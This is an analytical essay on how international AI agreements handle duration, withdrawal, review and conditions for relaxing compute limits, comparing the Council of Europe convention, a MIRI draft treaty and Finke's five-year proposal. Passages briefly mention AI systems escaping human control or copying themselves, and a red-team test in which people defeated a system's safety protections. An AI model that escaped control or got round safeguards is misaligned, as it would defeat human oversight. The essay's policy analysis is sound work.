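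Whether a government can exploit a review date depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. A government can make an NPT review conference fail, but that does not shorten the treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol, delay does not suspend scheduled cuts, so a reluctant government gains little by stalling. Under the USMCA, the agreement gets closer to expiring while a government delays renewal. The negotiators could have avoided this by having the agreement renew automatically unless two of the three governments objected, but the United States would then have lost the power to block renewal alone, which was much of what it wanted from a sunset clause.

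## The clauses in existing and proposed AI agreements

The first binding international treaty on AI has no end date, and a party can leave it within a few months without giving a reason. Researchers who want to limit the most advanced AI have proposed much stricter agreements, but no government has adopted one. The proposals differ most over what should end the limits.

### The Council of Europe convention

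The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization of 46 European states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on September 5, 2024. Parties must keep their public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must address the risks from private companies' use. The convention does not cover national defense, lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use. It therefore doesn't limit how powerful an AI system a company may train.

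Under Article 35, a party may denounce the convention at any time. The denunciation takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends, so a notice received on January 15 would take effect on May 1. A party can also change some of its commitments without leaving. Each party declares whether it will deal with private companies by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it may revise this declaration at any time.

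Amending the convention is harder than leaving it. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council's member states, has to approve an amendment, and then every party has to accept it, so a single party can block any change. Governments that want stricter rules could instead make a further agreement, because the preamble describes the convention as a framework that such agreements may supplement.

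The Council of Europe's AI convention has no fixed review date. Its parties must consult "periodically", and the Council's Secretary General must call a meeting if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks for one. At these meetings the parties can discuss problems, recommend interpretations and consider amendments. Each party must also report on what it has done within two years of joining, and periodically after that.

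The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council. It had 21 signatories when Albania signed on June 15, 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The European Union, which is not a member of the Council, ratified it on May 15. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* recorded that ratification in June but gave no date of entry into force, which suggests that the convention did not yet have the five ratifications it needed. If so, it could not have taken effect before October 1, 2026.

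### A halt with no end date

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a far more restrictive draft agreement, to be led by the United States and China. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

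The main limit is on training, in which chips adjust an AI model by performing enormous numbers of arithmetic operations. The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need the approval of American and Chinese inspectors. Owners must keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable or reduce the computing power needed to train it.

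Article XV makes the agreement unlimited in duration and includes a supreme-interests withdrawal clause with twelve months' notice. A departing state must notify the agreement's technical body. Unlike a party leaving the NPT, it does not have to name the extraordinary events behind its decision.

During those twelve months, the state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must move its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips out of its territory and into approved hands, or disable them permanently. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. A state leaving the NPT, by contrast, can keep its reactors. Refusing to give up the AI infrastructure during the notice period would be a breach.

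A former member would also remain exposed to what the draft calls protective actions. Article XII lets a party act against any state, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, the party must first use sanctions and other peaceful measures. The article also permits sabotage by cyberattack and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. The attacking state must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. Members promise not to treat such an action as aggression, but a state that has left is no longer bound by that promise. The draft also invokes the right of self-defense in the UN Charter.

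Scher and colleagues want these barriers because they fear that if one country withdrew to race toward superintelligence, others would follow. They point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program after it left the NPT. They also describe stronger barriers they chose not to include, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses. MIRI's *Summary* presents orderly withdrawal as one of the draft's alternatives to military conflict.

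### Who could change the limits

A fixed limit on training becomes looser over time if researchers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations five years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 243 times as many operations today. Their draft restricts research to slow this trend, but they expect some progress to continue, so it also includes a power to adjust the limit.

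The Coalition Technical Body, a permanent staff of specialists, tests new models and can propose changes to the training limits, the size at which a chip cluster needs monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. Its director can make a change immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. That change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, approves it. Each council member can veto any decision by the technical body.

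An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (2025), accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its withdrawal article is almost the same, but it distributes power differently:

| | Version published with the book | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members, five of them the permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China, with the option of adding others |
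| Changing technical limits | A majority of the council | The technical body, subject to a veto by any council member |
| Amending the articles | Acceptance by every party | Consensus of the council |
| Review | A conference of the parties every three years | A conference every three years, called by the council and open to all parties |

Article XIV of the book's version has a shortcut for amendments. If the council recommends an amendment, it passes unless even one party rejects it within 90 days, so silence counts as agreement. The drafters wanted amendment to be difficult so that short-term pressure would not weaken the treaty.

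Under the later draft, ordinary members cannot block an amendment. They can attend the review conferences and send the council recommendations, which it can ignore. The later draft also protects the United States and China from being outvoted on anything, whereas a majority of the council could have outvoted either of them on training limits under the first draft. Scher and colleagues explain that the agreement can respond faster if fewer parties have to approve a change, and that the two countries' lead in AI gives them most of the influence anyway. They still expect the consensus rule to protect the limits, because either country can refuse to loosen them.

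The proposal sets reviews every three years because AI changes quickly, and suggests that the interval may need to be shorter. As with the NPT, a failed review conference has no effect on the agreement.

### When the halt would end

The articles do not state when the limits should be lifted. Scher and colleagues discuss this in the paper that accompanies them, where they suggest four possible conditions:

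- Research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, has a record of success lasting several years.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent people from misusing AI or spreading dangerous systems.
- Governments have set up a cautious AI development project under global monitoring.

World leaders might add other conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. None of these conditions is in the articles, so meeting them would have no automatic legal effect. The Executive Council would still have to agree to raise the limits or amend the agreement.

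The paper expects the halt to last decades if necessary. It acknowledges that a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially, but questions whether anyone can know in advance how long alignment will take. It favors an agreement that allows for a long halt, which leaders could shorten later, over a short agreement that might expire too soon. It also rejects the argument that a brief pause would be enough because AI could soon do the alignment research itself. It argues that the first systems able to help might not be trustworthy, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build.

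### A five-year agreement

Finke starts from a similar limit on training but proposes a fixed term. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed, that some countries outside the agreement have a modest ability to develop advanced AI, and that members cannot remotely shut down each other's chips. Governments would then comply mainly to protect their reputations.

His agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organization would propose "relaxation conditions", which would loosen the limits once met. He expects the training limit to rise in steps. A "termination condition", which would end the agreement altogether, is an extreme case of a relaxation condition. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape human control.

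The parties would have to approve the organization's proposal. If they could not agree on it after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke does not discuss what happens if they also fail to agree on an extension, but a fixed term would ordinarily run out. He gives the final decision to governments because an independent body might choose conditions that some of them considered too lax or too strict. If unanimity seemed unachievable, the treaty could name a smaller group of states whose approval would be enough.

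The model for this arrangement is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, whose parties committed to research before they knew what limits to set. The Montreal Protocol set those limits two years later. Finke reverses the order because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. His limits would apply from the first day, and the parties would postpone only deciding how to relax them.

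A party could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke derives this period from a scenario in which an outside country obtains enough chips to train a model at the agreement's limit and starts building a data center for them. The fastest such data center so far took about four months to build, so members who gave notice when construction started would be free to respond by the time it opened. If no outside country could realistically develop advanced AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

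The four-month notice period is meant to let a threatened member leave in time to compete, while the twelve months in the MIRI draft give inspectors time to dismantle a departing member's AI industry. A member that lawfully left the MIRI agreement could not catch up with an outsider, because it would no longer have the chips. The draft relies instead on sanctions and force to stop the outsider.

### Seven ways to decide when limits loosen

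Finke compares seven types of condition using four criteria. Accuracy means the limits loosen if, and only if, the danger has fallen, even when companies with money at stake try to meet the condition only on paper. Verifiability means all parties can tell whether the condition has been met. Preservation of sovereignty means a government has a plausible way out if it changes its mind about the risks. Precedent means the same type of condition has worked in earlier treaties.

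| Type of condition | How it would work | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Limits stay unless all parties agree to change them | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Limits expire on a set date unless the parties extend them | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | A party decides to withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
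| No AI-related incidents | Limits loosen if AI already in use causes little harm | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Global AI project | Limits loosen once states develop AI jointly | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | Limits loosen once safety research and society are ready | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Later specification | The parties choose the conditions after the agreement starts | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

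These ratings are one researcher's judgments and are not entirely consistent. For an agreement with no relaxation condition, Finke rates precedent as medium in the table but low in the text. Finke ranks the criteria in the order accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect AI to bring large economic gains.

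A fixed date for relaxing the limits is easy to verify, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safer. An agreement with no condition for relaxing its limits avoids that problem, but the limits could outlast the danger. Some writers accept that risk because they think nobody should ever build AI above a certain level.

Counting incidents is also easy in principle. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. But someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose, and a good record with today's systems would be little evidence of how safe more powerful ones are. A global project would remove the pressure on companies to outpace each other, but states would first have to cooperate on a scale with little precedent. If the condition required a particular country to take part, that country could keep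 the limits in force by staying out.

Progress in preparedness is the only type that Finke rates high for accuracy, and it is the hardest to define. One option is for a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over, for example, 25 years, with and without the agreement. Governments might disagree with the council about which dangers matter most or how much risk to accept, and could be reluctant to join if the council's estimate bound them.

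The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems. Finke gives several examples without recommending any of them:

- Developers can prove mathematically that a useful AI system meets stated safety requirements.
- A capable system resists every attempt by paid testers to make it produce harmful output.
- Researchers can explain a capable system's output completely in terms of concepts that people understand.
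- Each government has submitted a plan for dealing with the effects of advanced AI, such as job losses.

The second example shows how much would depend on the wording. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours on a protected system. Many got harmful answers to some of the ten test questions, but none got them to all ten. When the developers opened a public challenge, several people completely defeated the protections within five days. If a condition had counted only the first result, the system would have met it despite failing the public challenge.

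The final recommendation combines four of the seven types. The fixed term gives the parties time, the new organization specifies the conditions later, those conditions are based on preparedness, and the withdrawal clause covers emergencies.

### Errors in the treaty comparison

An appendix to Finke's paper compares eight sets of earlier treaty terms and gets some details wrong in addition to the NPT's notice period. It places Japan's notice under the Washington Naval Treaty at the end of a "24-year period", although Japan gave notice less than thirteen years after the treaty was signed. It also dates New START's extension to a month before expiry instead of two days, and dates the United States' use of the Paris Agreement's withdrawal clause about three years too early.

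These mistakes do little damage to the proposal, because the four-month notice period rests on construction times and not on the treaties.

### Audits, public consent and a 20-year goal

In the two proposals above, limits apply first and the parties decide later whether to relax them. The MIRI draft, for example, would halt development until the council allowed it to resume. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) instead proposes a conditional treaty, under which companies could train models above a certain amount of computing power, but only under strict oversight. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models and of the companies' security and management, and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

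A public statement from October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people including researchers and public figures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would be lifted only if two conditions were met. As Scher and colleagues quote it, there must be "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", along with strong public support. The second condition matches none of Finke's seven types, since the public might reject a technology that experts considered safe. A treaty would have to specify who decides whether each condition has been met, which the quoted wording leaves open.

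*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that governments prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years, first through national laws and then through international institutions that keep rivalry between states from undoing those laws. The 20 years is a goal for how long the measures should last, not a fixed treaty term. A government could pursue it through an agreement of unlimited duration or through a five-year agreement renewed three times.

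## Fixed terms or permanence with review for an AI agreement

ControlAI's 20-year goal could fit inside several kinds of treaty, and so could most of the other limits proposed for AI. Earlier treaties and proposals offer four main designs:

- A lapsing term ends on a set date unless the parties renew it, as in New START.
- A rolling term starts again automatically unless the parties vote to stop it, as in Indonesia's 1995 plan for the NPT.
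- A permanent treaty with consensus review stays in force, and any party can block a change, as in the NPT today.
- A permanent treaty with adjustable limits lets the parties change technical limits without new ratification, as in the Montreal Protocol.

Finke proposes a fixed term, after which the agreement would lapse. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues has unlimited duration and allows its limits to be adjusted, but the United States and China can each veto an adjustment.

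| | Lapsing term | Rolling term | Permanent, consensus review | Permanent, adjustable limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | New talks at every expiry | New talks if enough parties want them | Parties can discuss evidence, but one can block a change | Limits can follow the evidence |
| Investment in safety work | Weakest near the end of a term | Fairly steady | Steady, but success may bring no reward | Strongest, if good results loosen the limits |
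| Preparation for the end date | Strong incentive | Weak unless a vote to end looks likely | None | None |
| Leverage of weaker parties | They can refuse to renew, if they can bear the result | Depends on the voting rule | They can block changes but not force them | Depends on the voting rule |
| Ease of exit | Wait for the date, or withdraw | Win a vote, or withdraw | Withdraw | Withdraw |
| Risk of freezing a bad bargain | Low | Medium | High | Medium, since the voting rules stay fixed |

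Safety research would be one of the main investments under an AI agreement. If the limits end on a set date regardless of what researchers find, a company gains nothing under the treaty by showing that its methods are safe, and may do better to spend the money preparing for that date. If the limits loosen as safety improves, a company that wants to train larger models has a reason to pay for the research. A fixed term also creates a hold-up problem, because a government that has funded better safety methods may have to share them to get the treaty renewed. The loss is probably smaller than in the climate model, since a country is safer when its rivals use its safety methods too.

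A country with no advanced AI industry would gain little leverage from a term that lapses. If the limits ended, the leading countries would pull further ahead of it, so its threat not to renew would be hard to believe. Some smaller economies have leverage through the chip supply chain. Scher and colleagues note that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential for advanced chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. The Netherlands could use its export licenses to bargain under any of the four designs. Most developing countries have nothing similar, so they would depend on a voting rule like the Montreal Protocol's double majority.

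### The case for a fixed term

The best argument for a fixed term is that governments know very little about what they would be limiting. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. Finke expects governments to change their minds about the risks and benefits of AI faster than they do on other subjects. Koremenos's argument that a fixed term works as insurance therefore applies, and a limit would protect nobody if no major power signed it. The insurance argument can appeal both to governments that suspect the limits are too strict and to those that suspect they are too weak.

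Her learning argument gives less support to a short term. Suppose advanced AI is dangerous and would cause a serious warning incident in one year out of twenty, on average. The chance of five years without an incident would still be 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, so an incident-free term would be weak evidence of safety. A strict agreement would also prevent the parties from gathering some of the evidence, because it would ban building the systems whose safety is in doubt. In five years the parties could learn a good deal about the cost of inspections and about one another's honesty, but their knowledge of the danger itself would depend mostly on what safety researchers could discover using smaller models.

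### The case against an end date

Companies can design a larger model, collect the data, order chips and build the data center before a limit on training expires, without breaking the limit. Article VI of the MIRI draft addresses a similar danger by letting the council cap the world's yearly production of AI chips, so that no member can stockpile them for use after withdrawing. Such a cap would be even more necessary under a fixed term, because the limit would end for every member at once.

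Renewal can also fail too easily. Finke imagines an agreement among China and NATO's 32 members. If each of the 33 governments independently had a 98 percent chance of agreeing to an extension, the chance that all of them would agree would be 0.98³³, or about 51 percent. The true figure would be higher, because governments influence each other and a small ally would come under heavy pressure to sign. Letting a smaller group approve the next phase, as Finke suggests, would also help. But a rolling term avoids the problem altogether, because the limits would stay in place if one government refused or delayed.

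The most serious argument against a fixed term is that the parties may be unable to undo the harm done during a lapse. When START I expired before its replacement was ready, the United States and Russia lost more than a year of inspections and then resumed them. During a similar gap in an AI agreement, a company could train a dangerous model or publish a method for making one. The INF Treaty required governments to destroy missiles they had already built, but a later AI treaty could not recall files that people had already copied.

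A simple rule shows when this argument justifies keeping the limits for another year. Let *D* be the cost of a year's delay in developing AI, *L* the loss from an irreversible disaster, and Δ*p* the amount by which another year of research would lower the chance of that disaster. Waiting is worthwhile if:

Δ*p* × *L* > *D*

Suppose a year's delay costs 5 percent of one year's world output, and a disaster would cost as much as 50 years of output. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. The result depends on both the size of the danger and progress in safety research. If research stalls, another year's delay doesn't reduce the risk, and the parties must choose between accepting that risk and keeping the limits permanently. The rule also assumes that the limits still work, which becomes doubtful as training methods improve.

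### Notice periods and construction times

A party may want to leave early under any of these designs. Finke recommends four months' notice, while the MIRI draft requires twelve. An example shows how each notice period would work if a country outside the agreement tried to overtake the members.

Suppose the outsider already owns 100,000 Nvidia H100s and starts building a data center for them today. It plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is the research group Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run the group knew of at the time. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision now common in training. If the run achieved 40 percent of that speed, it would take 72 days.

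Members would have far more hardware. The largest data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1,475,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On the same assumptions, it could complete the run in five days. Suppose a member with such a data center notices the outsider's construction at once and gives notice of withdrawal that day. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the typical building time at one to two years and the record at 122 days, for the first Colossus.

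| Months after construction starts | Record build (4 months) | Typical build (18 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider finishes its model | 6.4 | 20.4 |
| Member finishes, after four months' notice | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Member finishes, after twelve months' notice | 12.2 | 12.2 |

With four months' notice, the member finishes first in both cases. With twelve, it finishes almost six months after a record-speed build but eight months before a typical one. Finke's shorter notice period therefore protects members against the fastest construction yet seen, but it gives everyone less warning when a member leaves for a bad reason.

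Even four months leaves a margin of only about two months in the fast case, so members would have to spot the construction quickly. Epoch AI tracks large American sites with permits and satellite images. Low-resolution images are available roughly every three days, but clouds can hide a site and detailed images are sporadic. A government trying to hide a data center would also not publish its permits.

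Other assumptions in the example also understate how long the outsider would take. It starts with the chips already in hand, but buying that many takes roughly half a year. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies use most of their development computing on experiments and other work before the final run. An outsider could skip some of that work by copying known methods, but probably not all of it.

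### How far a compute limit drifts in five years

A fixed limit on training computation allows more capable models as methods improve, and the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite may be too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess that the computing power needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was also threefold. The table applies these rates to the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations, assuming that the rates stay constant and the parties never change the limit.

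| Yearly gain in efficiency | After five years, a run at the limit matches a run today of | Time until it matches 5 × 10²⁶ operations today | Limit needed after five years to hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 9.0 years | 3.1 × 10²² |
| 3× | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 5.7 years | 4.1 × 10²¹ |
| 10× | 10²⁹ | 2.7 years | 10¹⁹ |
| 50× | 3.1 × 10³² | 1.6 years | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ |

At the best-guess rate, the limit would permit the equivalent of today's 5 × 10²⁶-operation run little more than halfway through a five-year term. Lowering the limit to keep pace would soon become impractical, because a single H100 could perform 10¹⁹ operations in about three and a half hours and inspectors would have to watch individual chips. The last row mainly shows that nobody should project the highest rate over five years, since the steady limit would fall to the number of operations one chip could perform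 in four seconds.

These estimates are weak. They rely on few models, and the Epoch article acknowledges that one of its author's own published growth rates may be up to nine times too fast. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a figure above Epoch's whole interval, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six.

The limit itself might also slow the drift. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which the biggest design improvements saved more computing power in larger training runs. Ten years of progress may have made training only 20 times as efficient at about 10¹⁶ operations, compared with thousands of times at much larger scales. If companies can't train larger models, they can't get these extra savings. But the Epoch article attributes much of recent progress to better data,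 including text written by other AI models. Under an agreement that left today's large models in use, companies could keep using them to train smaller ones.

Growth in chip output puts a different kind of pressure on the limit by making it easier to break. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 98. A smuggler could then assemble the same computing power by diverting about a hundredth of the share of sales needed today. If training also became three times as efficient each year, a fixed share of sales could support training equivalent to about 24,000 times as much as today. The production cap in Article VI would reduce this pressure if the council used it.

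The drift weakens the protection that Scher and colleagues expect from their consensus rule, because either the United States or China can let the limits loosen in practice by refusing to tighten them. Consensus review and a lapsing term with a fixed numerical limit have the same defect. Negotiators could instead schedule a yearly reduction in the limits that takes effect unless the council agrees to stop it. They would need a trusted measure of AI progress to set the rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, offers a possible starting point by placing results from many tests on one scale.

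Finke also mentions the option of restricting capabilities directly. A treaty could, for example, ban systems that can copy themselves without human help or carry out cyberattacks above a certain level. Such a limit would not drift and might never need relaxing. However, it would be harder to verify than a limit on chips, which inspectors can count, because nobody yet has capability tests that a determined company could not get around.

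### What a departing state keeps

A state that leaves an AI agreement may already have everything it needs to benefit, whereas a state that leaves a missile treaty usually has to build the missiles before it gains much. If the state kept a data center like Colossus 2, it could train a model of Grok 4's size within a week of its notice period ending. The other parties would have little warning beyond the notice period, and if they left too, the agreement would end in a race that began on the same date for everyone.

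The MIRI draft therefore requires a departing state to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If the state could still buy chips afterward, it would need about six months to get them, during which it could build a data center, and then 72 days for the run in the example. The run would finish more than twenty months after the state gave notice, or much later under an effective embargo. In either case, its researchers would keep their knowledge, which no exit clause can remove.

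This protection requires states to give up a great deal of sovereignty. One critic of the draft asked why a superpower would hand power to a body from which it could never take it back, and recalled that the Soviet Union had rejected international control of nuclear weapons after the Second World War. A co-author replied with little confidence in the particular withdrawal terms, which were outside the team's expertise, but thought the incentives would still favor joining. If leaders feared superintelligence, members would have chips to run existing AI, while outsiders would have no chips or would risk other countries disrupting their AI projects, so leaving would look unattractive.

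The reply explains better why a small country would join than why a superpower would stay. It depends on leaders remaining afraid, but a withdrawal clause matters most when a new government no longer shares its predecessor's fears. If the United States withdrew, it would have to disable its chips or move them to a place approved by a council whose only other founding member is China. If it refused, the remaining members could impose sanctions or use force, but force against a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous. The withdrawal terms are therefore less credible for superpowers, whose membership matters most to the agreement, than for small countries.

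### Terms that AI systems enforce

Treaties usually weaken with time because officials retire, governments lose interest and new weapons make old limits irrelevant. Advanced AI might remove some of these causes. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI able to match humans at most work would make it possible to preserve detailed goals exactly. Institutions built from such AI could then pursue those goals competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

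Their claim is about what would be technically feasible, so it does not show that governments would create such an institution. Holden Karnofsky had called his case for lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, partly because no detailed technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues later supplied one. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that sources of disruption might also disappear. New inventions have often destabilized those in power, but this would stop once people had invented all the major technologies, and better forecasting would help rulers avoid mistakes.

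A more modest form of AI enforcement could arrive sooner. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments use AI agents that obey instructions unless an action would violate a chosen treaty. If other countries could verify this, a government's promises would be more believable. Weaker countries might benefit most, because a country that gives up its AI program in return for a share of later profits has little leverage once the program is gone. Agents that automatically kept the other countries' promise to share could partly replace that leverage.

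AI agents that enforce the treaty would make the exit clause more important. If they stop enforcing it against a state that lawfully withdraws, they bind that state only until its notice period ends. If they continue, the state can't leave in practice, whatever the text says. Permanence also becomes riskier, because the agents would keep enforcing a flawed limit or an unfair voting rule that states might otherwise have let fall into disuse. Negotiators could make the limits on AI permanent but give the enforcement system a fixed term, so that people have to reapprove it periodically. This would bring back some of the danger of a lapse, but inspectors and ordinary diplomacy could still support the limits until the system was renewed.

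### Interim agreements and the Intelsat precedent

Governments can also sign temporary terms with a duty to negotiate permanent ones. Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global system of communications satellites, began this way. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents Intelsat as evidence that countries can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology.

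In August 1964, eleven countries signed an interim agreement creating Intelsat, a satellite communications organization. The United States had the satellites and rockets, and its company Comsat managed the system and held about 61 percent of the votes. Other governments accepted this partly because the arrangement was provisional. The agreement required Intelsat's governing committee to recommend permanent terms by January 1, 1969, and the members to meet afterward in a conference, so that the new terms could take effect by 1970.

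The negotiators missed that target by three years. The conference opened in February 1969, governments signed the permanent agreement in 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. The interim agreement stayed in force until then, so the delay did not interrupt service. The permanent terms capped any one member's vote at 40 percent and phased out Comsat's role as manager, so the weaker members gained from the second negotiation.

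A country that likes the interim terms has a reason to stall. A promise to negotiate can achieve little on its own, as the five nuclear powers' duty to negotiate disarmament under the NPT shows. Intelsat's members had a deadline for a report and a conference to discuss it, but they also shared a commercial interest. A satellite network is worth more when more countries use it, so the United States had reason to make concessions. Limits on AI would require countries to give something up, and the leading ones might be content to keep temporary terms that favored them.

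An interim AI agreement could copy Intelsat's timetable and its rule that the old terms continue until new ones take effect. It would also need a way to tighten the training limit in the meantime, because if efficiency rose tenfold each year, a three-year delay would make a fixed limit a thousand times looser. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws on Intelsat to plan a joint project to build advanced AI, and recommends that the project avoid locking in major decisions where possible. An agreement that only limits AI could apply the same principle by settling the inspections and first limits now and leaving the permanent voting rules and the conditions for relaxing limits to the successor agreement.
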